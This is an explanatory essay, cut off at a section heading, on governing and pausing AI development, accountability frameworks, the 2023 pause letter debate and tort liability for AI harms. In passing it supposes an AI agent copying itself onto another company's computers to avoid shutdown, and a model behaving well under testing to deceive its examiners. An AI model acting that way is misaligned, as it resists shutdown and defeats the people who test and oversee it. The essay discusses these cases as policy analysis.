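# Slowing or governing AI development, and making AI systems accountable

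## Controlling the pace of AI and making AI systems accountable

AI governance is the body of laws, company rules and international agreements meant to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. Proposals take two broad forms. Some apply to the whole field and limit what developers may build, when, and how fast. For example, a government might forbid companies to train models above a certain size. Others apply to particular systems and the people who make and run them. These proposals ensure that someone can ask what a system did and why, and can hold a person or an organisation responsible for it, as when a court orders a hospital to explain an automated diagnosis.

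The choice between these approaches became a public dispute in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies said the technology was advancing too fast. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' predicament, which is that each can slow only its own work.

An AI model is a program that gains its abilities through training, in which a computer adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of examples or score well on set tasks. Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build still more capable ones. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

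### Information, discussion and sanction

In everyday politics, "accountability" can mean almost anything good. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of the European Union's institutions, complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a court, a parliament, a regulator, an auditor or a company's board. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

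Accountability, as Bovens describes it, is a relationship with three parts. The actor gives the forum information about what it did. The two then discuss it, and the forum can challenge both the information and the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgment, and a sanction must be possible, though it need not be imposed. The sanction may be informal, like bad publicity, and it may come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot punish an agency, but a parliament can act on the ombudsman's findings. Transparency alone does not meet this standard. A company that posts a safety report on its website is accountable only if another body can question the report and act on the answers.

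Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same three parts to AI and illustrates them with Magna Carta (1215). Under clause 61, the barons of England were to elect twenty-five of their number as a forum. Any four of them could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, and the twenty-five could enforce the charter "with all their might", which Kun reads as military force. For AI, he adds a step in which the developer updates the system after the judgement, because looking back is meant to improve later conduct. Bovens similarly notes that actors who expect a bad verdict often change course before they receive one.

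"Accountable AI" means that a developer, a company or a public body answers for what an AI system did, because the system itself cannot pay a fine or lose its job.

Most of the practical tools for making AI systems accountable provide information about them. Logs record what a system did, when, and with what inputs. A datasheet describes where a training dataset came from and how its makers collected and cleaned it, and a model card reports how the trained model performs in different settings. An audit is an examination of a system by the company's own staff (an internal audit) or by outsiders (an external audit).

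Kun cites an audit of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by algorithm, as an example of an external audit that went well. In 2020 Wilson and colleagues examined whether pymetrics correctly tested its models against the four-fifths rule, a US guideline on discrimination in hiring. The rule treats a selection method as harmful if one group's hiring rate falls below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. If employers hire 50 of every 100 men who apply, for example, they must hire at least 40 of every 100 women. The company helped the auditors with its code, and the auditors agreed to give it 30 days to fix any fault before they published. Pymetrics passed, but the auditors reached their judgement without the discussion that Bovens calls for, and their only sanction was publication. Kun also cites a warning from Birhane and colleagues about "audit-washing", in which a powerful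 organisation uses an audit to look accountable without being so.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose attaching a person's name to every consequential decision about a frontier system, so that the forum has someone to question. They would also record who supplied the evidence, who objected, and whether anyone could still undo the decision. They concede that such a record provides only answers until someone can act on it.

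### Governing, slowing and pausing

Governing the field means setting binding rules on who may develop advanced AI and under what conditions. Such rules need not change the speed of development. For example, requiring a licence that every applicant obtains within a week slows nobody. Slowing means deliberately reducing the rate at which AI capabilities advance. Its advocates in 2026 call it pacing. *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, insisted that pacing did not mean stopping. A pause is a temporary stop to some defined activity, such as training models above a stated size. A conditional pause begins only when a stated test result or event occurs, and ends when stated safeguards exist.

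A law can make AI developers more accountable without slowing them down. If a statute required developers to keep logs, publish model cards, name a responsible officer and answer a regulator's questions or face a fine, a company could comply fully and still immediately start training a model ten times larger. Rosenbacke and colleagues took this approach in designing their own first step, and write that "Nothing in this paper asks anyone to slow down." Conversely, a cap on compute would slow developers without requiring them to explain anything.

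The two approaches overlap when AI systems must be checked before release. The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to show that they comply with its rules both before and after deployment. A developer who must wait for an assessment can release systems only as fast as assessors can review them. Kun notes that Raji and colleagues, who devised a widely cited procedure for internal audits in 2020, saw the audit partly as a way to slow development.

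### Who holds which position

In their 2025 book *Superagency*, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the writer Greg Beato defend holding AI developers accountable without requiring them to get permission first. In the book's introduction, *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, Hoffman argues that bans and pauses fail because people compete as readily as they cooperate, and that coordination gets harder as a technology grows more powerful. He adds that experts cannot foresee every consequence, so developers should release products in steps, watch what happens and correct course, a practice that OpenAI calls iterative deployment. At a 2025 meeting that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?*, Hoffman used cars as his model, since regulators forced a reluctant industry to add seat belts after cars were in use and they could see what was going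 wrong.

Kun finds this far too forgiving. In his reading of the book, customers are the forum, and their only sanction is to take their business elsewhere, as if the king had told the barons to leave England if they disliked his plundering. Hoffman asks for somewhat more in his spoken remarks. At the same meeting, he said that companies should have safety plans and be able to answer questions about them. In an interview for Conversations with Tyler, *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI (Ep. 183)*, he predicted an early rule that some person must own and govern every AI, so that there is an "accountability chain". A regulator who can ask questions and mandate seat belts is a real forum, but still acts mostly after release. Hoffman, who sits on Microsoft's board and was an early backer of OpenAI, acknowledges that critics may attribute his optimism to his investments.

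Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later started Inflection AI with Hoffman, reached a different conclusion. According to Kun, Suleyman argued in 2023 that prohibitions would probably fail but that development should slow to give people time to build structures for governance, including accountability. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since both men doubt that bans can hold. If Hoffman's argument about competition is sound, it also counts against an agreed slowdown, and anyone who shares Suleyman's view has to explain why rivals who would evade a ban would comply with a slowdown.

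If nobody could hold an AI system to account, one option is not to build it. Kun cites Mitchell and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that "fully autonomous AI agents should not be built", and observes that a ban would remove the need for accountability.

Others want no special measures. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay for the Technology Liberation Front, the libertarian policy writer Adam Thierer described a choice between a red light, where innovators need permission first, and a green light, where they do not. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that he prefers the government to enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself. The investment firm a16z takes a similar view. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI, not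 its development. The White House was also scornful of the calls of September 2026. President Trump dismissed the companies' warnings, ynet reported, and his adviser David Sacks wrote that companies that wanted to slow down should do so without asking for permission.

### The Houston teacher scores

A dispute over a school district's software shows that accountability can work, and how long it can take. In 2007 the Houston Independent School District, the largest in Texas, hired the software company SAS to calculate value-added scores, which estimate how much each teacher has raised students' test results. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins (2012), in *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System (SAS® EVAAS®)*, report that the district paid about $500,000 a year and used the scores to award bonuses. By spring 2011 it was also citing low scores as a reason to end contracts, and that spring it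 declined to renew the contracts of 221 teachers. A union official estimated that scores played a part in more than 100 of those decisions. The district did not answer the researchers' request for the actual number.

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas described the method in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). The software compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to produce an index. Teachers who scored 2 or higher were rated "well above" average, and those below −2 were rated "well below". Teachers at −1.99 and −2.01 received different ratings, although an expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between them. In 2012 the school district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per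 cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

Nobody outside SAS could check the scores. The company treated its code as a trade secret, and the district had no access to it and did not audit the results. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher but could not reproduce the scores. The district would not promptly correct a known mistake, because doing so meant paying to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which could change everyone else's scores.

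The teachers' union and several teachers sued in spring 2014. Their suit was one of more than a dozen like it around the country, according to Education Week (2017). In May 2017 the judge threw out their claims that the scores were irrational, too vague and unequal in their effects. He let one claim go forward, that teachers lacked due process because they had no meaningful way to find errors in scores that could get them dismissed. He relied on an earlier case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests when their urine samples were no longer available to retest. Kun writes that the teachers "won in court", which overstates this ruling. The district then settled. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a release by the national teachers' union, AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on scores that they could not independently test, and to pay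 $237,000 in legal costs.

The settlement came about ten years after the first bonuses and about six years after the contract decisions of 2011. The lawsuit provided evidence about the scores, a place to contest them, and a judge who could stop their use, all of which the district's own procedures lacked. The remedy applied to the district's policy, so SAS could keep its secrets and continue developing its software. It also came too late for teachers who had already left, and the suit had sought an injunction but no damages.

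### When releases outrun the audits

The delay in Houston did harm, but the problem stayed about the same size while the case was in court. The teachers knew which system had scored them and which employer had acted on the scores, and the district could stop using the system.

Several companies might instead be racing, each releasing a new frontier model every two months, while a thorough audit takes four. The auditors find every model acceptable, but by the time they report on one, its maker has released two more, perhaps with that model's help. Every report is accurate and every company follows the rules, yet at any given time, nobody has finished checking the most capable systems in use. Hiring more auditors would let them examine every model, but would not by itself make any audit shorter. Each company could give a court a satisfactory account of its conduct, because no single company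 sets the pace of the race.

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check it. They distinguish the limits of current science, which may leave even a patient examiner unable to explain a model, from building systems faster than anyone can check them, which they regard as a choice. Publishing both figures would reveal the gap between them, and closing it would require quicker checks or slower releases. A rule that no model may be released before its audit ends would make audits a limit on the pace of releases as well as a way to hold companies accountable.

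Hoffman's comparison with cars offers a reply, since regulators caught up with the car. Regulators could do this because crashes were visible, each crash did limited damage, and manufacturers could fit seat belts to the next model. Hoffman makes an exception where those conditions don't hold. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that developers should be cautious about openly publishing a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces, because someone could adapt the model to give advice on making anthrax. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, even if everyone knows who published them.

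The positions therefore differ on whether people can trace a given hazard to one system and whether they can correct it after the harm has begun. With the Houston scores, people could do both, though slowly. The disputes over frontier AI since 2023 are about which of its hazards resemble those scores, and which can't be traced to anyone answerable or can't be repaired.

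## The 2023 letter for a six-month pause and its critics

In March 2023, thousands of people signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the letter. Many of its critics also wanted to restrain AI companies, but thought that holding them accountable for their products would do this better than a pause. That September, a group of people who all feared AI debated a pause and could not agree on it either.

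### What the letter asked for

The signatories called on all laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month, and it was then probably the strongest model in the world. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors", and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue.

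During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. A system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement that laboratories might at some point need independent review before training, and might agree to limit the growth of compute, and they said that point had come.

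The letter also called for accountability measures, including new regulators dedicated to AI, a system for tracking capable models and large stocks of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes. It also asked for provenance and watermarking systems, which mark synthetic text or images so that people can recognise them and could also help trace leaked models. These proposals cover all three parts of Bovens's definition of accountability. Regulators would be the forum, audits and tracking would inform them, and liability would provide a sanction.

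The signatories wanted both a pause and accountability, but they did not link the two. They set a minimum length for the pause but no test for ending it. Legislatures rarely create a working regulator in six months, and the signatories did not say whether training should resume if no regulator existed by then.

The threshold was also vague. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute's explanation referred to models "larger" than GPT-4, but a better-trained small model can be more powerful than a large one. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the compute it used, so a rival could not have checked its plans against either figure.

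The letter had more than 2,000 signatures within days and 27,565 by 5 May. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. Some early names were false. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that they included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and that the institute began to verify new signatories.

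### Present harms and future ones

The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, as evidence that AI posed "profound risks". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected. In a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), they accused the signatories of worrying about imaginary "powerful digital minds" while companies were hurting people with existing systems. They blamed this focus on longtermism, a moral outlook that gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

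The four authors named three harms. Companies exploited workers and took other people's data to build their products. Synthetic media was spreading, reinforcing oppression and polluting public information. Power was concentrating in a few hands. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model architectures, label synthetic media, and answer for what their products generate. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They also wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as migrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs.

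Sasha Luccioni, another researcher at Hugging Face, called the letter "misdirection" in a remark to the news site Motherboard, quoted on the blog Birchtree. She asked for more transparency about training data and capabilities, and for laws on where and when people may use language models.

The two camps agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. The DAIR authors endorsed watermarking and acknowledged that the letter had asked for it. Their claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is overstated, since its signatories had also warned of propaganda and lost jobs, and had asked for audits and liability. The DAIR authors did not defend the speed of development either. They wrote that the race towards larger models was a set of profit-driven decisions that regulation should shape.

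The critics' stronger complaint about the pause itself was that it would have left GPT-4 and every earlier model in use, and the data and labour practices behind them unchanged. A company could have complied for the full six months without compensating any artists or moderators.

Accountability works better for some of the DAIR statement's examples than for others. An artist whose work a company copied can name the company, and a court can order it to pay. It is harder to see how a court would deal with concentrated power, because no single output causes it. A firm could document every dataset, answer every question about its products, and still grow more dominant each year.

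The DAIR authors also assumed that talk of future danger draws attention away from present harm, and their only evidence was the press coverage the letter received. Even if they were right, that would not show how likely the future dangers are. A pause to keep AI systems under human control is wasted if they would never escape it, but if they might, and people could not regain control, holding someone accountable for the damage would come too late. The two camps disagreed mainly about how likely such a loss of control is, and the DAIR authors offered more scorn than argument on that question.

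### Who gains from a pause

Some critics questioned the interests of the people behind the letter. Mitchell told Reuters that it set out a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI" (the Future of Life Institute). PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis suspected a commercial motive. He wrote in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the threshold was set exactly at OpenAI's best model, so everyone else could catch up while OpenAI waited, and that many of the signatories worked for companies that would benefit.

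This is a fair reason to distrust Musk's signature, but most of the prominent signatories were academics with no rival model to sell. Opponents of the pause had interests too. Christina Montgomery and Francesca Rossi of IBM, who argued against it in *How to keep AI development moving without compromising safety and security*, described a platform that IBM had built for monitoring AI models. These motives may explain why people took a side, but they don't show whether their arguments are right.

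### Existing law and rules for uses

Montgomery and Rossi wrote that both today's systems and the solutions were "within our control". They pointed to IBM's internal ethics board, which sets policies for the company's AI work. They recommended that governments adopt "precision regulation", which puts the strictest rules on the most dangerous uses of AI and avoids rules on the technology itself. They also asked for a national privacy law in the United States.

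Under this approach, a bank would face strict rules if it used a model to assess loans, but few if it used the same model to summarise meetings. The approach works when harm comes from a particular use, but offers less protection against a model that is dangerous in itself, for example because anyone who obtains it can put it to thousands of uses. It also conflicts with the DAIR proposals, since a duty to publish training data and architectures regulates the technology rather than its use. People who wanted accountability instead of a pause did not agree on what companies should have to disclose, or to whom.

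In the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, Adam Thierer, Brent Orrell and Chris Meserole went further, arguing that the United States already had most of the law it needed. They said that civil rights and consumer protection law applied to algorithms, that agencies could recall defective products, and that courts could develop new standards "as actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". They also listed voluntary schemes, such as the risk management framework that NIST, the US standards agency, had published in January 2023.

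Existing law has forums and sanctions, which the NIST framework lacks. But the Houston teachers waited years for a remedy. Waiting for actual problems before acting is sensible only where people can repair the first one.

The three authors also doubted that a pause would work. They wrote that a unilateral halt would help China, and recalled that the Soviet Union had secretly kept developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. In its article *AI time to press the pause button*, the British computing society BCS also said that an international pause would fail, and it rejected the idea that AI threatened human existence. These objections are separate, because someone who fears AI as much as Bengio does could still conclude that China would ignore a pause, as several people in the September debate did.

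### The forum debate of September 2023

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, hosted a week of essays on pausing AI. Scott Alexander summarised them in *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and some had signed the March letter, but the organisers could find nobody to argue for the six-month pause it requested. Alexander called the letter a compromise that people had signed to show support for something else.

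One practical reason was that most participants expected companies to need more than six months to prepare their next large training run anyway, so a company could have promised to pause and changed nothing. The situation would also have been the same after six months unless somebody had used the time well.

David Manheim wanted to use the pause to build a regulator. Under his plan, governments would restrict frontier models until an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration could test them for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or spreading copies of themselves. This fills the gap in the March letter by tying the end of the pause to a regulator being ready. Alexander expected such a regulator to be overcautious, like the American agencies that approve medicines and nuclear plants. He thought this would be worth accepting if AI might destroy the world, but not if it would only produce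 more spam.

Others wanted to pause later. An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory proposed a conditional pause, triggered by a test of dangerous abilities. The test might measure whether a model could copy itself onto new computers and keep running without help. Developers would have to stop when the model could complete, say, 80 per cent of the necessary steps with 80 per cent reliability. They could continue after showing that the danger would not arise.

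The researcher gave several reasons to prefer this to an immediate halt:

- Safety researchers would have more capable models to study when the pause came.
- Evidence of danger would be clearer by then, so governments would probably keep the pause going for longer.
- Most people can accept a rule against building very dangerous systems, even if they disagree about which systems those are.
- Nobody would have to give up work that they were already doing.

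The researcher conceded that an immediate pause is easier to explain and harder to cheat. Manheim thought waiting for a test result was risky, because governments take years to negotiate agreements and might not have finished when a model crossed the threshold. Alexander argued that a sufficiently capable model might behave well under testing to deceive its examiners, or might be dangerous even inside a closed test environment. In either case the trigger would come too late, because the developer has to build the model before anyone can test it.

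A conditional pause also needs someone to run the test and someone to enforce the result. If the developer does both, it judges itself, as Anthropic largely did under the written promise it published that same month. An outside examiner needs access to the model, the right to question the developer, and a way to make the developer stop. A conditional pause therefore depends on accountability much more than the March letter's pause did. An outsider could enforce a fixed limit on compute by counting chips, without testing what any model could do.

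Nora Belrose opposed every version of the pause. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she argued that researchers learn to control AI by testing their ideas on capable models, and that a pause would stop this testing. She also argued that a pause would push development into countries with looser rules and that developers would find loopholes. For example, they might escape the limit with a model that has fewer parameters than GPT-4 but uses them more efficiently.

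In the comments, Belrose estimated a 1 to 2 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from developers failing to make AI follow human intentions. If governments managed to enforce a worldwide pause, she thought there was a 30 to 40 per cent chance that the powers they needed would lead to tyranny. On those figures, even a pause that removed all the danger from AI would create far more risk than it removed. Manheim answered that treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons had limited them without producing a world dictatorship. Alexander put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 per cent, and thought a global treaty much more likely to fail than to enslave anyone. Belrose's conclusion depends mostly on her estimate of the chance of tyranny, for which she offered little evidence.

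Manheim came away more pessimistic about getting a full moratorium. He also concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions and very little was about values. People who expected AI to be controllable opposed a pause, and those who didn't expect this were mostly willing to change their minds about particular systems if they saw evidence of safety. Audits and tests are therefore useful for more than assigning blame, since their results could change which side people take.

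### Overhang

Belrose and others also feared that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. Chips would keep improving during the pause and companies could keep buying them, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it was over. People call this unused capacity a hardware or compute overhang. On this argument, a sudden jump is more dangerous than steady growth because developers have fewer chances to find faults in slightly weaker models first.

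The size of the leap depends on the length of the pause. If the compute available for training grows by a factor of *g* each year, the largest possible training run after a pause of *t* years is *g* to the power *t* times as large as before. If compute grows fivefold a year, for example, the largest run would be about 2.2 times as large (the square root of five) after a six-month pause and 3,125 times as large after a five-year pause.

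An increase of 2.2 times is modest by the industry's standards. At the same rate of growth, a company that trains a new flagship model once a year uses five times as much compute for each one as for the last. If a six-month pause delayed the next model, that model could use about eleven times as much compute as its predecessor. The company would miss whatever it might have learned from a model in between, but it would have no more compute than it would have had on that date without the pause.

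Even a 2.2-fold increase depends on companies buying chips at full speed when they cannot use them to train larger models. Much of the growth in compute comes from spending, and some companies would presumably spend less. If spending stayed level and only the chips improved, with computing power per dollar doubling every two and a half years as Belrose assumed, the increase after six months would be about 15 per cent. Researchers would keep developing better training methods with smaller models, which could add to either figure.

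In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that leapt forward after a delay, and found none. People discussing the post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI researchers, found a partial exception in land speed records, but the fast progress did not last. This history is weak evidence, since few of these technologies resemble AI, where a company with idle chips can simply start a larger training run.

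A longer pause would need some protection against overhang, such as limits on chips. *We're Not Ready*, another essay on the forum, describes a pause that would also stop companies from building the hardware most useful for large training runs. The pause would end in small steps, with a new pause whenever the next step looked too dangerous. Belrose thought hardware limits were politically unlikely because the same chips have many other uses. Manheim agreed that stopping for a while and then lifting every limit at once would be dangerous, but he said that nobody in the debate was proposing this. The March letter had come close, since it called for a six-month pause and set no limits for afterwards. Overhang was a minor objection to a pause that short, though. The letter's vague threshold and lack of a plan for ending the pause were more serious faults.

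### After the six months

No laboratory paused in response to the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. The six months would have ended in September 2023, during the forum debate. By then Musk had announced his own AI company, xAI, which gave some support to the suspicion that he had wanted time to catch up.

Other signatories later called for more than a pause. In October 2025 Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed a new statement from the Future of Life Institute calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public supported it. Free-market critics responded much as they had to the letter. Castro (2025), in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, argued that a ban rested on speculation and would weaken the United States. He recommended incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems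 instead.

Two of the critics who had stressed present harms, Mitchell and Luccioni, moved closer to accepting limits. Mitchell wrote the 2025 paper against fully autonomous AI agents that Kun cited, with Luccioni among her co-authors. They still did not ask for a halt to larger models. They proposed a limit based on how much control people hand over to a system, whatever its size.

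## Liability for harm in place of permission to build

People who oppose both a pause and new licences can still hold AI developers accountable by supporting the right of people harmed by AI to sue. As in the Houston case, a lawsuit can supply the information, discussion and sanction that accountability requires. A company that expects to pay damages for an accident also has a reason to prevent it. If the threat of damages were strong enough, governments would not have to decide who may build which AI systems.

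Tort law determines when someone who has suffered harm can recover the loss from whoever caused it. Under a negligence rule, injurers pay only if they took less care than the court thinks they should have. Under strict liability, they pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. American courts mostly apply negligence and keep strict liability for a few especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

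### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) asked when the threat of a lawsuit controls a risk better than safety rules do. He named four conditions: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether they can escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when those who might cause harm understand the risk better than the government does, because it lets them choose their own precautions. An AI developer has tested its model and knows which safeguards it skipped, while a regulator learns mostly what the developer reports. This favours liability, but less so for catastrophes, because the developer does not know how likely they are either. A regulator that collected reports from every company might also spot a common fault before any one company did.

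The largest AI companies can pay for most of the harm they are likely to cause. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), observed that none of the incidents leading laboratories had recently disclosed had caused more than $1 billion in damage. Only much larger harms would exceed what these companies can pay.

Developers whose AI systems cause harm may never be sued. A hospital that loses its records to a cyberattack may never learn which model wrote the malicious code. Other victims know whom to blame but lose too little to make a case worthwhile. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives an example in which a victim would have to spend 200 to recover 100, so never sues. The injurer then has no reason to take a precaution that costs 1 and would cut the chance of harm from 100% to 1%.

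Liability costs less to enforce than inspection when thousands of people could cause harm but few do, because courts act only after someone is hurt. This saving matters little for frontier AI, since only a handful of companies train the largest models and a regulator could examine them all.

Shavell concluded that governments should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he showed that neither liability nor regulation controls risk properly alone. Regulators know too little, and injurers who might escape suit or be unable to pay take too little care, so using both is generally better. For frontier AI, a rule could set minimum precautions, and liability would give developers a reason to do more if they knew their model was unusually dangerous.

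### Strict liability as a brake

The choice between negligence and strict liability affects both how many models companies release and how carefully they build them. Suppose a developer spends *x* on safety, leaving a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would do harm *h*. The total cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, and the best level of spending minimizes this sum. A strictly liable developer that can pay in full bears the whole sum, so it chooses that level. A developer under a negligence rule also chooses it if courts set the standard of care correctly, because meeting the standard frees it from liability.

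Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm that remains even after it has taken proper care, while negligence does not. For example, a release might bring in $600 million, require $100 million of safety work, and still leave $1 billion of expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). Under negligence, the developer does the safety work and releases the model for a gain of $500 million, while society as a whole loses $500 million. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to bear that $500 million loss itself, so it would hold the model back. Strict liability can therefore slow development without any rule about speed, but only if the developer has enough money to pay for the harm.

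### Harm beyond the developer's assets

Lawyers call an injurer "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay everything a court might order. The term usually refers to small firms and people of modest means, but AI could make very rich companies judgment-proof too.

Suppose a developer with $500 billion in assets releases a system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion in harm, about a third of what the United States produces in a year. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected liability is $50 million, and its incentive to take care is a twentieth of what it should be.

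A $200 million testing programme that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $500 million of expected harm, but would save the developer only $25 million in expected liability. A company that cared only about money would skip the tests. It would also release the model from the previous example, because strict liability would now add $50 million to its costs instead of $1 billion. A negligence rule that required the tests would not help, since they would still cost more than the expected liability for skipping them.

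Shavell lists several remedies. Courts can also hold a richer party liable, such as a parent company or a lender that could have withheld money. Governments can make insurance compulsory, or threaten managers with prison, which may deter those who would risk their shareholders' money. They can also tax the risk in advance. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 has a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 million in pollution damage. It could not pay for the accident, but it could pay a $10,000 tax equal to the expected harm.

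The same tax on the AI developer would be $1 billion, which it could easily afford. But somebody would have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance before the release, and an agency able to do that would already have most of the information it needed to decide whether to permit the release.

### When no claimant or court survives

If a disaster killed everyone, or left no working courts, the developer would pay nothing, however rich it was. Raising damages to correct for injurers who escape liability, a common remedy, also fails here. Shavell shows that if an injurer is caught with probability *q*, the court should multiply the damages by 1/*q*, so a polluter caught one time in four should pay four times the harm. As *q* approaches zero, the required damages grow without limit, and at zero no award is large enough.

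The developer's staff would die too, which gives them a reason for caution apart from the law. This reason is weaker than it seems, because employees may weigh the risk to their own lives against their own gains and give little weight to other people's lives. If they also believe a rival will build the same system anyway, they may think holding back would save nobody.

Liability can sometimes deter irreversible harm. Courts award damages for deaths every day, and although the money cannot bring anyone back, the prospect of paying it makes factories and hospitals safer. The deterrent works as long as the injurer expects to be sued and can pay.

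Even then, liability leaves the decision to the developer, who may be wrong. A company that sincerely believes the chance of disaster is one in a billion will release its model under any liability rule, even if the true chance is one in a hundred. When a court exposes such a mistake after an ordinary accident, other companies become more careful, but nobody can use the lesson after an unrecoverable one. A check before release gives someone else a chance to find the mistake while the company can still correct it.

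### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts that compensation is impossible after the worst disasters. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes making developers pay for those risks earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Punitive damages are money that a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

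Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to run its payroll. The agent copies itself onto a supplier's computers to avoid being shut down, and removing it costs the supplier $2 million. The developer would owe about $2 million under ordinary rules, but under Weil's proposal a court could add a sum based on the chance that the same fault would have led to a catastrophe.

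Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a notice for a talk Weil gave that February, describes more of his plan. Developers would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance that increased with their models' dangerous capabilities. Punitive damages would cover the risks that nobody could insure. According to Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the plan would require changes to American law, which currently requires proof of negligence and restricts punitive damages.

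In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil bases strict liability for frontier AI on an existing doctrine, comparing it with blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which courts treat as abnormally dangerous. The doctrine covers activities that are uncommon and remain risky even when people take care. Training a frontier model is uncommon, but running an AI agent is becoming ordinary, so the doctrine might cover developers but not the people who use their models. Shavell argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* for dropping the requirement that an activity be uncommon, because it exempts common activities no matter how dangerous they are.

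The size of the punitive damages depends on how often small accidents give warning of large ones. If no court would survive the disaster, the developer would pay damages only if a smaller accident reached court first, so awards in those cases must cover the whole expected harm, which was $1 billion in the earlier example. If one release in 100 led to such a case, the average award would have to be $100 billion, which the developer could pay. If only one in 1,000 did, the award would have to be $1 trillion, twice the developer's $500 billion in assets. The proposal can therefore fully correct the developer's incentive only if at least one release in 500 leads to such a case.

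The proposal could also lead developers to prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of disaster. In the payroll example, the developer might train its agents never to copy themselves onto a customer's or supplier's computers, but leave their tendency to resist shutdown unchanged. Weil acknowledged this problem in an online discussion. He would allow punitive damages only where the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. The condition is sensible, but to apply it a court would have to understand why the model misbehaved, which even the developer may not know.

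The court would also need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Estimates in the forum debate of September 2023 differed by a factor of ten or more, and juries would probably disagree at least as much. Awards would vary by the same factor, because they are proportional to the estimated probability.

### Causation, insurance and delay

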